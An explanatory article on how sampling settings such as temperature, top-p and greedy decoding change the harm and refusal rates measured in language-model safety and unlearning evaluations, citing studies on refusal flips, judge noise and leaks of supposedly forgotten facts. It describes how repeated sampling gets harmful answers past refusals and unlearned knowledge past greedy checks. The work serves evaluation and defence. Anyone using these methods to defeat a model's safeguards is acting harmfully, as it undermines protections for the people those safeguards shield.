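# How sampling randomness changes the risk measured in language model evaluations

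## How sampling settings turn a model's probabilities into answers

A large language model is a program that continues text. Given a question, it computes a probability for every possible next token, which may be a word, part of a word or a comma. A much simpler routine then picks one token and adds it to the text, and the process repeats until the answer is complete. Sampling settings are the rules for picking each token. Developers choose these settings, and most users never see them. The same model can refuse a request under some settings and fulfil it under others.

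Safety evaluators give a model dangerous or improper requests and count the harmful answers. The easiest way to make the count repeatable is greedy decoding, which removes randomness by taking the most probable token at every step. Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, describe one greedy answer per prompt as the usual basis for success rates in research on attacks. Most products use random sampling instead. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025), a study of how much book text a model can reproduce, calls greedy decoding rare in practice and treats random sampling as closer to realistic conditions. A harm rate measured with greedy decoding can therefore be too low or too high for the systems most people use.

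### From scores to probabilities

A model's vocabulary is a fixed list, typically of tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. For each token $i$ the model computes a raw score $z_i$, its logit, from all the text so far. The softmax function turns these scores into positive numbers that add up to one:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on why AI agents behave differently from run to run, gives the example of a customer-support agent with four possible next steps, each treated as a single token. The logits are 2.5 for looking up the order, 1.35 for escalating the case, 1.0 for asking a clarifying question and −1.0 for denying the request. Softmax converts these to probabilities of 63.7%, 20.2%, 14.2% and 1.9%.

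The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed after the tokens before it. *Large Language Models* (2026), a mathematical treatment of the subject, writes it as

$$P(y_1,\dots,y_L) = \prod_{t=1}^{L} P(y_t \mid y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

with the user's question counted among the preceding text. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $9.5 \times 10^{93}$ different continuations of only twenty tokens, by Hydari and Iqbal's count. Nobody can go through such a list and add up the harmful entries, so evaluators have to estimate risk from answers that they have drawn.

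### Temperature, top-k and top-p

Temperature is a number $T$ that divides every logit before the softmax:

$$p_i(T) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

At $T=1$ the probabilities stay as the model computed them. A lower temperature moves probability towards the leading tokens and a higher one spreads it out. In the customer-support example, denying the request has a chance of about 0.1% at $T=0.5$ and 7.9% at $T=2$. A compact way to put the rule is that temperature raises the odds between any two tokens to the power $1/T$:

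$$\frac{p_i(T)}{p_j(T)} = \left(\frac{p_i(1)}{p_j(1)}\right)^{1/T}$$

As $T$ approaches zero, the probability of the token with the highest logit approaches one, so sampling approaches greedy decoding. The formula would divide by zero at $T=0$, so software that accepts "temperature 0" usually switches to greedy decoding as a special case. The limit differs from greedy decoding when tokens tie exactly for the highest logit, because the formula splits the probability equally among them, while greedy decoding always picks the same one.

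Top-k and top-p sampling discard tokens before the draw. Write $V$ for the set of tokens that survive. The surviving probabilities then grow in proportion until they again add up to one:

$$\tilde p_i = \frac{p_i}{\sum_{j \in V} p_j} \quad \text{for } i \in V, \qquad \tilde p_i = 0 \quad \text{otherwise}$$

Under top-k, $V$ holds the $k$ most probable tokens. Under top-p, or nucleus sampling, $V$ is the smallest set of top-ranked tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$. For the support agent at $T=1$, top-k with $k=2$ keeps two options, looking up the order and escalating, whose probabilities become 75.9% and 24.1%. Top-p at 0.9 keeps three options, because the top two originally add up to only 83.9%.

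Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) introduced the top-p rule in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, working with GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. They objected to top-k because no single $k$ suits every position in a text. A small $k$ makes the text bland where hundreds of next words are reasonable. If only one or two are reasonable, a large $k$ lets in unsuitable words, and rescaling then increases their probabilities. Top-p adapts the size of the set to the position.

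Whether a sampling setting reshapes the probabilities or discards tokens matters a lot for safety work. Temperature makes a token more or less likely but, at any value above zero, never impossible. Top-k and top-p can reduce the small probability of a harmful answer's first token to exactly zero.

### Policy, judge and harm probability

In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with choosing actions, a policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action. For a language model, the policy $\pi$ is the model together with its sampling settings, and $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that it answers prompt $x$ with text $y$. Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues (2024) define nearly the same object in *From Decoding to Meta-Generation*, a survey of ways to generate text. Their "generator" is a model plus parameters such as temperature, which together give a distribution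 over outputs. The deployed policy is the one users interact with. It includes the default sampling settings, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions, placed before the user's question) and any filters on inputs or outputs.

A judge is the person or classifier that labels an answer harmful or harmless. Beyer and colleagues use a specialised language model as judge; it gives each answer a score between 0 and 1, and they count scores above 0.5 as harmful. Write $J(x,y)=1$ for a harmful answer and 0 for any other. The harm probability of a prompt under a policy is then

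$$h_\pi(x) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, J(x,y)$$

$h_\pi(x)$ is the probability that the judge labels one freshly sampled answer to prompt $x$ harmful. The harm rate on a test set is the average of $h_\pi(x)$ over its prompts. The subscript $\pi$ is necessary because a model's harm probability for a prompt depends on how answers are sampled.

### A prompt where the first token decides

Take a request that the model should refuse, and suppose that at $T=1$ the first token opens a refusal with probability 0.97 and a compliant answer with probability 0.03. Suppose too that the opening settles everything, so that every compliant opening leads to an answer the judge labels harmful. The odds are 0.97 to 0.03, about 32 to 1 in favour of refusing, and temperature raises them to the power $1/T$. The harm probability is therefore

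$$h(T) = \frac{1}{1 + (0.97/0.03)^{1/T}}$$

The last column below turns it into the expected number of harmful answers if users put the question a million times.

| Sampling settings | Harm probability | Harmful answers per million |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 0 | 0 |
| T = 0.5 | 0.1% | about 960 |
| T = 0.7 | 0.7% | about 6,900 |
| T = 1 | 3% | 30,000 |
| T = 1.5 | 9% | about 90,000 |
| T = 1 with top-p 0.95 | 0 | 0 |

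The model is the same in every row. An evaluator who tests it with greedy decoding and reports zero harmful answers is correct for greedy decoding, and also for top-p 0.95, because the refusing token's probability alone exceeds the 0.95 threshold. But a product that samples at $T=1$ would give 30,000 harmful answers in a million, which the greedy test misses.

A small change in settings can make the harm probability under top-p nonzero. If the threshold rises from 0.95 to 0.98, the refusing token no longer reaches it alone, so the compliant token returns with its full 3%. Raising the temperature can have the same effect. In Hydari and Iqbal's formulation, truncation acts on the probabilities after temperature has changed them, so the refusing token falls below 0.95 at a temperature of about 1.18. The harm probability under top-p 0.95 is exactly zero up to that temperature and 5% just above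 it. A developer who raises the temperature from 1.1 to 1.2 would see no harmful answers to this prompt before the change and roughly one in twenty after it.

### Greedy decoding rounds each prompt to 0 or 1

Under greedy decoding the policy puts all its probability on one answer, so the harm probability of a prompt can only be 0 or 1. *Extracting memorized pieces* similarly notes that a greedy test for memorisation yields one bit of information, which is whether the passage came out. Two prompts with harm probabilities of 0.03 and 0.0000001 under sampling look the same in a greedy test.

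Greedy decoding can overstate a model's harm rate as well as understate it. Suppose a test contains the first prompt, which the model usually refuses, and a second prompt that it usually answers, with a harm probability of 0.60 at $T=1$. Sampling at $T=1$ gives an average harm rate of 31.5% for the two prompts. Greedy decoding gives 0 for the first and 1 for the second, so its average is 50%. The greedy figure is too low for the first prompt and too high for the second, so whether the total is too high or too low depends on how many prompts of each kind the test set contains.

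The errors can also cancel. Suppose a test set has ninety prompts with a 0.03 probability of a harmful answer and ten with a 0.60 probability. The harm rate is 8.7% under sampling and 10% under greedy decoding. An evaluator comparing these totals might conclude that sampling settings hardly matter, even though greedy decoding misstates the risk for every prompt, giving 0 instead of 0.03 and 1 instead of 0.60.

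*Reliability Under Randomness* (Grover, 2025) tested three open models on 240 small arithmetic problems, running each problem once with greedy decoding and four times at each of three temperatures. The two instruction-trained models scored almost the same under greedy decoding and at $T=1$: Mixtral-8x7B answered 30.4% and 30.3% correctly, and Qwen2.5-3B 11.7% and 12.1%. OLMoE-7B, which had no instruction training, fell from 5.8% to 3.8%. Grover credits instruction training for the stability, which is plausible, but the comparison includes only one model without that training, and that model differs from the others in other ways too. The similar totals also don't show what happened on individual problems. The probabilities may have been so concentrated that sampling rarely left the greedy path, or sampling may have lost some correct answers and gained others. The study shows that accuracy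 can be nearly the same under very different sampling settings, but it tested only arithmetic, so it is not evidence about refusals.

Greedy rounding is least stable near a tie. If a complying opening has a probability of 0.499 and a refusing one 0.501, a tiny change in the logits can move the greedy result from 0 to 1, while the sampled harm probability barely changes. Such changes happen on live services even when the model is unchanged. Hydari and Iqbal relay an explanation from Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, that servers process many users' requests together in batches, and the make-up of a batch can alter the order of the arithmetic, which changes the last digits of the logits. Temperature 0 on a shared server therefore doesn't guarantee a repeatable answer.

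### The greedy answer is neither the likeliest nor the safest

Greedy search, which takes the most probable token at each step, does not in general produce the most probable answer, because each choice considers only the next token. *Beyond Tokens* (2026), a survey of decoding methods, notes that greedy search may miss high-probability words that come after a less probable one.

Greedy decoding can miss a refusal even when that refusal is the most probable complete answer. Suppose a model begins to comply with probability 0.55 and begins to refuse with probability 0.45. Greedy decoding takes the compliant opening. Compliant answers vary, so the continuation it follows has a probability of only 0.30, and the full answer has probability $0.55 \times 0.30 = 0.165$. Refusals are formulaic, so the stock refusal has probability 0.90 after its opening and $0.45 \times 0.90 = 0.405$ in total, which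 makes it the most probable complete answer. On this prompt, greedy decoding is also less cautious than sampling at $T=1$, which would refuse 45% of the time.

Greedy decoding can also round the harm probability to the farther whole number. Suppose a compliant opening has probability 0.40 and refusals are split between two openings, "I" at 0.35 and "Sorry" at 0.25. The harm probability is 0.40, but the greedy result is 1 because the compliant opening is the most likely token. If instead one refusing opening has probability 0.40 and two compliant openings have 0.35 and 0.25, the harm probability is 0.60 but the greedy result is 0.

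Searching for the most probable complete answer would not fix the test. In machine translation, Welleck and colleagues report, exact search for the most probable output often returned an empty text, which is harmless but useless. They give the example of a coin that lands heads 51% of the time. The most probable result of a hundred flips is a hundred heads, but no one should expect to see it. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same point about text, that being the most probable at every step gives a sequence hardly any advantage over many steps. If each token of a hundred-token greedy answer has probability 0.9, a random draw reproduces that exact answer about once in 38,000 attempts. Most of the other draws may well say much the same thing in different words, which is why the harm probability is the sum of the probabilities of all harmful answers and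 doesn't depend only on the most probable answer.

### How an early token settles the later ones

The 0.97/0.03 example assumes that the first token fixes the rest of the answer. Each chosen token becomes part of the text from which the model computes the next probabilities. Once an answer has begun with "I can't help", the likely continuations are those that follow similar openings in the training data, so a recipe is unlikely.

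In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) measured this on GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model now several generations old. They first recorded one complete answer to a question. At each position in it, they swapped in the other tokens that had a fair probability, had the model finish the answer many times from there, and used a language model to extract each final answer. The resulting curve shows how likely each final answer is at each position. Across seven tasks, they found many "forking tokens", single tokens whose replacement led to a different outcome. Some were just a punctuation mark or a space. The last few tokens of an answer were often nearly certain given what came before.

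In one of their examples, a model answered a trivia question by greedy decoding. When continuations were resampled from points along that answer, the most common final answer was the correct one, the actress Robin Tunney, until the 34th token. There the distribution suddenly concentrated on a wrong name, Mia Sara. A greedy test would therefore record a wrong answer that sampling from the start would have given less often than the correct one. This is a single case chosen to illustrate the method, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

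In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024), Qi and colleagues argue that standard training against harmful answers concentrates its effect in the first few tokens. Where this holds, a two-way choice at the first token is a reasonable approximation of a refusal. But the concentration depends on the training method. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares a staged training scheme with a standard one, and measures how strongly each pushes down the tokens of unsafe answers at each position. Averaged over three models, the push between positions 20 and 100 was 3.3 under standard training and 9.0 under the staged scheme.

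When training reaches deeper into the answer, the harm probability becomes a product of at least two factors, the chance of a compliant opening and the chance that the answer stays compliant afterwards. If half of the answers with compliant openings turned into refusals, the 3% in the example would become 1.5%. Temperature applies at every token, so it affects both factors, and the simple formula for $h(T)$ no longer holds.

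A changed token affects more of what follows in a software agent, which calls tools and acts on the results, than in a chat. In Hydari and Iqbal's support example, a few different tokens turn an order lookup into an escalation. The tool then returns different information, and every later step starts from a different situation. A judge evaluating an agent has to label the whole run as its "answer".

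### Why harm need not rise with temperature

Every increase in temperature adds harm in the 0.97/0.03 example, but this does not hold in general because of two separate effects.

When a model chooses between two tokens, raising the temperature moves both probabilities towards one half. For the prompt with a harm probability of 0.60 at $T=1$, the probability is 0.69 at $T=0.5$ and 0.57 at $T=1.5$, so a higher temperature reduces harm. Averaged over this prompt and the one with a harm probability of 0.03 at $T=1$, the harm rate falls from 50% under greedy decoding to 34.7% at $T=0.5$, 32.4% at $T=0.7$ and 31.5% at $T=1$, then rises to 32.8% at $T=1.5$.

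The other effect comes from the rest of the vocabulary, which the two-token example leaves out. Holtzman and colleagues describe an "unreliable tail" of tens of thousands of tokens, each with a low probability, that together carry more weight than they should. Add such a tail to the example: let refusing have 0.969, complying 0.03, and 50,000 senseless tokens share the remaining 0.001 equally. The temperature formula then gives these probabilities for the first token:

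| Temperature | Refusing | Complying | Senseless |
|---|---|---|---|
| T = 1 | 96.9% | 3.0% | 0.1% |
| T = 1.5 | 67.8% | 6.7% | 25.5% |
| T = 2 | 12.0% | 2.1% | 85.9% |

As temperature rises, compliance increases and then falls below its starting point, because the tail of senseless tokens gains probability faster than any other tokens. Each later token adds another chance of sampling from the tail. If every position had a tail like this one, an answer at $T=1.5$ would have about a 0.3% chance of getting through its first twenty tokens without a senseless one, compared with 98% at $T=1$. A judge will mostly label gibberish harmless, which is correct because nobody can use it.

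Holtzman and colleagues had GPT-2 continue 5,000 passages under each method and computed perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is under the model's own probabilities. Human text scored 12.4. Untruncated sampling at $T=1$ scored 22.7, and the text often became incoherent. Greedy text scored 1.5, and 74% of the greedy passages ended in a repeated loop. Top-p sampling at 0.95 scored 13.1, close to human text. Current models are far better than GPT-2 and may stay coherent at higher temperatures, but any model produces noise when its distribution is completely flat.

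In the three-way example, high temperature is riskier when the tail is discarded than when it is kept. Top-k with $k=2$ removes all the senseless tokens, and compliance then rises from 3% at $T=1$ to 9% at $T=1.5$ and 15% at $T=2$.

Beyer and colleagues gave plain harmful requests to Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, and sampled 1,000 answers to each. The share of requests with at least one harmful answer (the attack success rate at 1,000, or ASR@1000) peaked near $T=1$ and dropped sharply at higher temperatures as the text became incoherent. They sampled without top-p, so the peak could well be at a different temperature for a product that excludes the least likely tokens.

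## Refusal tests at different temperatures

Researchers test real models by keeping the model and the prompts fixed, repeating each prompt under several sampling settings and having a judge label every answer. Some report that a fifth or more of harmful prompts get a refusal in one run and an answer in another. Others find that the harm rate of the whole test set hardly depends on temperature. Both can be true of the same model, because changes from refusal to answer and from answer to refusal cancel out in the average. This explains much of the disagreement but not all of it, since the average harm rate rises with temperature in some experiments.

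### How many prompts flip

The flip rate is the share of prompts on which a model refuses in some runs and complies in others. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026) measured it on four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. The 876 prompts were plain harmful requests, without jailbreak tricks, from the public collections AdvBench and HarmBench. Each model answered every prompt 20 times, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures, with top-p and top-k switched off. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, sorted the 70,080 answers into refusals, partial answers and full compliance.

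Across all 20 runs, the label changed at least once on 18.4% of prompts for Gemma 3 12B and on 26% to 28% for the other three models. In the next table, the temperature is fixed, so only the seed varies between the five runs.

| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T = 0 | 4.9% | 5.1% | 12.0% | 9.2% |
| T = 0.3 | 9.9% | 12.7% | 17.6% | 15.4% |
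| T = 0.7 | 11.3% | 17.2% | 18.6% | 20.1% |
| T = 1 | 12.6% | 23.6% | 18.4% | 22.8% |

Llama's flip rate keeps rising with temperature, while Qwen 3's is nearly flat from T = 0.3 upwards. Even a low temperature, which a developer might choose for consistency, produces much of the instability.

These figures count any change among the three labels as a flip, so a prompt counts even if the model refuses four times and gives a hedged half-answer once. Larsen also rescored the answers with two labels, which is closer to the definition above. The average 20-run flip rate then falls from 24.9% to 17.8% if partial answers count as compliance, and to 11.4% if they count as refusals. The flip rate also depends on the judge. For Llama 3.1 8B, it was 32% with Llama 3.1 70B as judge and 27.3% with Claude.

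A flip rate also depends on how often the evaluator repeats each prompt. If a prompt has harm probability $h$, then $n$ independent runs produce both labels with probability

$$1 - h^n - (1-h)^n$$

For $h = 0.1$, the chance of a flip is 18% with two runs, 41% with five and 88% with twenty. With enough runs, any prompt whose harm probability is neither 0 nor 1 will flip. So a flip rate means little without the number of runs. Larsen's 20-run figures exceed the five-run figures in the table partly because each prompt had more chances to flip.

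Requests for copyrighted text were by far the least stable in Larsen's data. One of them drew 2 refusals, 11 partial answers and 7 full ones. It is debatable whether quoting a song does any harm, which may make both the model's answers and the judge's labels less consistent. Requests about self-harm were the most stable. Larsen also found that, within each model, the prompts with the most compliance were the least stable, and takes this as a sign that models respond inconsistently to borderline requests. That may be true, but part of the correlation is arithmetic. When a model refuses a prompt most of the time, each additional complying answer also departs from the majority label, so compliance and instability rise together.

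### Why the harm rate can stay the same

Prasad and Pal (2026), in *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment*, ran a larger experiment on nine models from six families. They combined six temperatures from 0 to 1 with three levels of numerical precision, for 161 configurations and about 322,000 responses. An ensemble of six models judged the responses. Among the models they call vulnerable, their measure of decision instability peaked at 53.0% at T = 1, even where the average attack success rate changed only modestly. This peak shouldn't be read as typical. It may also be based on a different number of runs and labels from Larsen's figure, so comparing the two percentages directly is risky.

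By contrast, an older benchmark, *SORRY-Bench*, seems to suggest that sampling settings don't matter for refusal tests. Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024) gave 440 unsafe requests to 56 models, mostly at T = 0.7, and recorded how many requests each model fulfilled. They chose that temperature because they considered it closest to real applications. To check the choice, they ran the test three times on 26 open models and called the impact of random sampling "generally negligible". They also repeated it with greedy decoding on six models, and the results closely matched the main ones.

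The fulfilment rate, however, barely reflects flips. Suppose that, in a test of 100 prompts, a model always refuses 50, answers 30 harmfully with probability 0.2, and answers 20 harmfully with probability 0.7. The expected fulfilment rate is 20%, and greedy decoding also gives 20% if it produces the more likely outcome for each prompt. Yet in five sampled runs, the model would answer about 37 of the 100 prompts harmfully in some runs but not in others.

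The same point holds in general. For a test with $m$ prompts, the expected share on which two sampled runs disagree is

$$D = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} 2h_i(1-h_i)$$

and, if the answers are independent, the standard deviation of the harm rate from one run to the next is

$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{D}{2m}}$$

If two runs disagree on 20% of SORRY-Bench's 440 prompts, $\sigma$ is only 1.5 percentage points. The largest possible $D$ is 50%, when the model is equally likely to refuse or comply with every request, and this raises $\sigma$ to only 2.4 points. Xie and colleagues would therefore have seen a small spread over three runs if the model were perfectly consistent, and still a fairly small one if it were completely inconsistent. Their result suggests that the benchmark's total is precise, but it doesn't show whether individual refusals are stable.

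*Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) provides data on how flips cancel. Kaya compared three chat models of 3 to 4 billion parameters with copies that store each weight in 8 bits instead of 16. The copies are nearly identical in quality but differ slightly in every calculation. Kaya used greedy decoding for all answers and supplied the first eight tokens of a compliant reply, which leaves many prompts close to the boundary between refusing and complying.

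Switching to the 8-bit copies changed the label on 9.6%, 10.1% and 3.0% of the 562 prompts. The harm rates moved by +0.7, −1.2 and −1.2 points, none distinguishable from zero. For the first model, Qwen2.5-3B, about 54 labels changed, about 29 towards harm and 25 away from it. If each change were equally likely to go either way, a net shift of around 1.3 points would be typical.

By contrast, Kaya found a real shift after storing the same model's weights in 4 bits. The judged harm rate rose from 18.0% to 24.2%, and 101 labels changed, 68 towards harm and 33 away from it. The total number of changed labels is a poor guide to which way the average will move, because that depends on the balance between changes in each direction.

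### When the average does move

*Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making Before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) varied temperature, top-p and top-k on two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, trained with a method called PreSafe. PreSafe teaches a reasoning model to decide whether to refuse before it starts to write out its reasoning. The attack success rate generally rose with temperature, and cancellation can't account for a steady rise like this. On WildJailbreak, a collection of disguised harmful requests, the rate rose steeply above T = 0.8. Higher top-p and top-k settings also raised it, but by less.

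One would expect a rise in a model that refuses nearly everything, because its probability of giving a harmful answer is low for most requests and has more room to go up than down. At T = 0.6 and top-p 0.95 the 7-billion-parameter model gave harmful answers to 5.4% of the direct requests in another test set, StrongReject, and to 18.8% of those in WildJailbreak.

There is some reason to doubt the size of the effect. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, judged the answers in the temperature experiment. Chen and colleagues compared four candidate judges against their majority verdict. By that standard, GPT-4o-mini caught 97.8% of the harmful answers, but only 76.8% of the answers it called harmful were harmful. If it tends to mistake rambling text for useful help, some of the increase at high temperature comes from the judge.

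Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, used the 440 requests of SORRY-Bench to compare T = 0 with T = 0.7. They tested Llama-3.2-1B, Mistral-7B and many versions of both that they had trained further on harmless question-and-answer data. The Llama-based models always had a higher average harm rate at T = 0.7, while the Mistral-based models showed no discernible effect. Since temperature changed one model family's results on the same prompts, the prompts alone can't explain the close agreement that Xie and colleagues saw between greedy and sampled results.

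The Llama result is hard to explain with the two-option arithmetic of the previous section, which says that a higher temperature should lower the harm probability for a prompt that a model usually answers. In one configuration the retrained Llama models fulfilled between 73% and 82% of the unsafe requests at T = 0.7. Perhaps greedy decoding made the small model repeat itself, as happened with GPT-2, and the judge didn't count the repetitive text as help, but Fraser and colleagues didn't test this. They also caution that the results from five differently seeded training runs overlapped a good deal, so a team that had trained only one model might have reached the opposite conclusion. Their use of min-p sampling at T = 0.7 may also hide part of the effect, because it drops every token less than a tenth as probable as the leading one and so removes the rarest compliant openings.

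In Larsen's experiment, the average rate of full compliance was lowest at T = 1, at 3.0%, compared with roughly 6% across all four temperatures, based on the label counts. Larsen suspects that some high-temperature answers were too incoherent to count as help. This is plausible because the setup did not exclude the least likely tokens from sampling. Some answers may also have shifted from full to partial compliance, which the 3.0% does not include.

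These experiments don't support a general rule that warmer sampling is more dangerous. The average rose for two models trained to refuse and for a family of small Llama models, stayed about level for Mistral and for most of the models Prasad and Pal describe, and fell in Larsen's test. To find out whether warmer sampling raises or lowers a particular product's risk, an evaluator has to measure it under that product's settings.

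Benchmarks nevertheless differ widely in the temperature they use. Fraser and colleagues list values of 0.01, 0.7 and 1.0 in published safety tests. The value of 0.01 comes from a 2024 benchmark by MLCommons, an industry consortium. At that temperature, a 51% to 49% split between two tokens becomes about 98% to 2%, so sampling is almost the same as greedy decoding.

### Why answers change at temperature 0

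Larsen's models flipped between refusing and complying on 5% to 12% of prompts at T = 0, even though greedy decoding involves no random draw. Results can still vary because of the computer's arithmetic and how the judge labels responses.

Computers store numbers with limited precision and round after each step, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the terms. Suppose a machine keeps three digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which it rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it first adds the two small numbers to get 0.8 and then adds 100, the result rounds to 101. A language model computes each logit from sums with thousands of terms, and the graphics processor splits these sums into pieces that it adds separately.

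This causes the batching effect that Thinking Machines Lab identified in September 2025. The processor may divide the same sum differently in a large batch of requests than in a small one. An identical batch would give an identical answer, but a customer can't control which other requests are in the batch. The changed digits matter only when two tokens are nearly tied, but this can happen at many points in an answer of several hundred tokens.

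Larsen found that all five greedy answers matched exactly on 73.4% of prompts for Llama 3.1 8B but on only 17.6% for Qwen 2.5 7B. Larsen considers batched arithmetic the likely cause but didn't rerun the test with strictly deterministic software settings, which would have settled the question. Qwen 2.5's text varied on 82% of prompts, but most of these differences didn't affect the label, which varied on only 9.2%.

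Output at temperature 0 can be fully repeatable. Kaya regenerated 100 greedy answers from each of two models on a single Apple computer and got the same text every time. This fits the batching explanation, because no other users' requests could alter the calculation on Kaya's machine. However, the models and software also differed from Larsen's.

Some flips come from the judge rather than the model being tested. Larsen ran the judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, at its default temperature of 1, so its verdicts were also random samples. For 154 prompts, Qwen 2.5's five greedy answers were identical, yet the judge gave mixed labels on 9 of them. These account for 9 of Qwen 2.5's 81 flips at T = 0.

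Nine is a minimum, because the check is possible only where all five texts match. If the judge were equally inconsistent on all 876 prompts, it alone would cause about 51 of the 81 flips. That estimate is rough, since it extrapolates from nine cases and identical answers may be easier to judge than the rest. For Llama, the judge gave mixed labels on 1 of the 643 prompts with five identical answers, so judge noise probably explains few of its roughly 45 flips. Larsen could not make the comparison for Qwen 3 or Gemma. The T = 0 row of the table therefore combines flips caused by the model with flips caused by the judge, in proportions that are unknown for two of the four models and uncertain for the others.

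The random draw still appears to be the largest source of flips at ordinary temperatures. In Larsen's data, the mean flip rate over five runs rises from 7.8% at T = 0 to 19.4% at T = 1. This difference only approximates the effect of sampling, because a prompt can flip for several reasons at once and the judge may be less consistent on stranger text.

Kaya's experiment better separates the sources of variation. Rerunning the models with greedy decoding changed nothing, while storing their weights in 8 bits changed 3% to 10% of the labels. Two sampled runs of the same unaltered model disagreed on 15.1% of prompts for Qwen2.5-3B and 18.9% for Llama-3.2-3B, even at the fairly conservative settings of T = 0.7, top-p 0.8 and top-k 20. Storing weights in 8 bits disturbs the calculation far more than changing the order of addition does, so sampling probably has a much larger effect than batching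 for these models. The prefilled openings make these rates higher than they would be for ordinary prompts.

### Which models and prompts the tests cover

Nearly all of this evidence comes from small open models. Larsen, Kaya, Fraser and Chen tested models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. Xie and colleagues included large commercial models in their benchmark, but the 26 models they sampled repeatedly were all open. Outside researchers can't always change the temperature of commercial models. OpenAI's interface for o1-preview and o1-mini fixed it at 1, which ruled out a greedy test.

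It's unclear which way the results would change for the largest current models. Stronger safety training might push harm probabilities closer to 0 and leave fewer prompts whose outcome varies between runs. But a model that reasons at length samples thousands of tokens before it refuses or complies, and two runs can diverge at any of them. Larsen also used no system prompt, so the setup differed from a typical deployment in more than temperature. All of these studies tested single requests, so they didn't measure how flips build up over a long conversation or an agent's sequence of actions.

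The labels are another weak point because automated judges produced almost all of them. Kaya labelled 800 replies by hand as a check. For Qwen2.5-3B, the human labels, weighted to represent the full test set, imply a harm rate of 38.3%, compared with the judge's 21.1%. Much of the gap comes from replies that hit the 128-token limit just as they began to comply, which Kaya counted as harmful and the judge often did not. If the judge makes the same error in every run, it causes no flips, so a perfectly repeatable test can still be wrong about the harm rate by a factor of almost two.

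## Training that changes only the most likely answer

Greedy and sampled harm rates can agree because greedy decoding understates the risk on some prompts and overstates it on others. If the greedy answer is harmless on every prompt in a test, no overestimates offset the underestimates, and sampling can only raise the measured harm rate. Training can cause this by making a safe token slightly more likely than an unsafe one while the unsafe token keeps a large share of the probability.

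Researchers have studied this most closely in machine unlearning, which is extra training meant to remove particular material, such as private data or copyrighted text, from a model without retraining it from scratch. Developers then ask the model about the removed material, usually with greedy decoding, and check that it no longer gives the right answer. *Forget What Comes Next* (2026), which proposes a new unlearning method, still scores greedy answers on two standard benchmarks, TOFU and MUSE.

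### How probability stays behind the top token

Suppose a model has learned that an invented novelist was born in Lisbon, and a developer wants to remove this fact. Assume that "Lisbon" is a single token.

| | Lisbon | Madrid | All other cities | Greedy answer | Leaks per 1,000 sampled answers at T = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 80% | 15% | 5% | Lisbon | 800 |
| Light unlearning | 30% | 55% | 15% | Madrid | 300 |
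| Deep unlearning | 0.1% | 85% | 14.9% | Madrid | 1 |

Both unlearned models pass a greedy test, although one leaks 300 times as often as the other. Further unlearning risks damaging the model's other abilities, so a developer who relies on the greedy test has a reason to stop as soon as Madrid becomes the most likely answer. At T = 0.2 the lightly unlearned model still leaks about 5% of the time, but top-p at 0.5 would stop the leak.

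Training can also meet its objective without removing the fact. A common method, negative preference optimisation (NPO), takes a reference answer $y$ to a question $x$ and minimises

$$\ell_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\log\left(1+\left(\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)$$

where $\pi_0$ is the model before unlearning and $\beta$ is a positive constant. The loss falls whenever the exact reference sentence becomes less probable. In a ten-token sentence, only one token may name the city. If training lowers each of the other nine from 0.9 to 0.6, the sentence becomes 38 times less probable while the city's own probability stays the same, and the fact can still come out in different words. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, make a similar criticism of unlearning in general: training against a fixed list of answers suppresses those answers and leaves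 paraphrases available.

### Sampling from models that had passed greedy tests

Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024) were the first to state the problem formally, in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*. One of their test cases was a version of Meta's Llama 2 that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. An answer counted as a leak if it contained the keyword for the question. Under greedy decoding, the model appeared to have forgotten the books. Scholten and colleagues then sampled with top-p 0.9, normally drawing 1,024 answers per question, and calculated an upper confidence bound on each question's leak probability. The bound exceeded 10% for 38% of the questions.

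An upper bound is higher than the observed leak rate, but here the difference is small. With 1,024 answers and 99% confidence, a bound of 10% corresponds to about 80 leaks, or 8% of answers. The keyword test is a bigger weakness, because a keyword can appear in a lucky guess and the experiment had no comparison model that had never seen the books.

Their other unlearning experiments used TOFU, a set of questions about 200 invented authors, and Phi-1.5, a small Microsoft model. They scored answers by ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both the answer and the reference. On one question, pairs of unlearning methods had identical greedy scores but clearly different spreads over 1,024 sampled answers. For two older methods, the average sampled score across the benchmark matched the greedy score, and Scholten and colleagues took the spread of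 sampled scores around that average as the sign of leakage.

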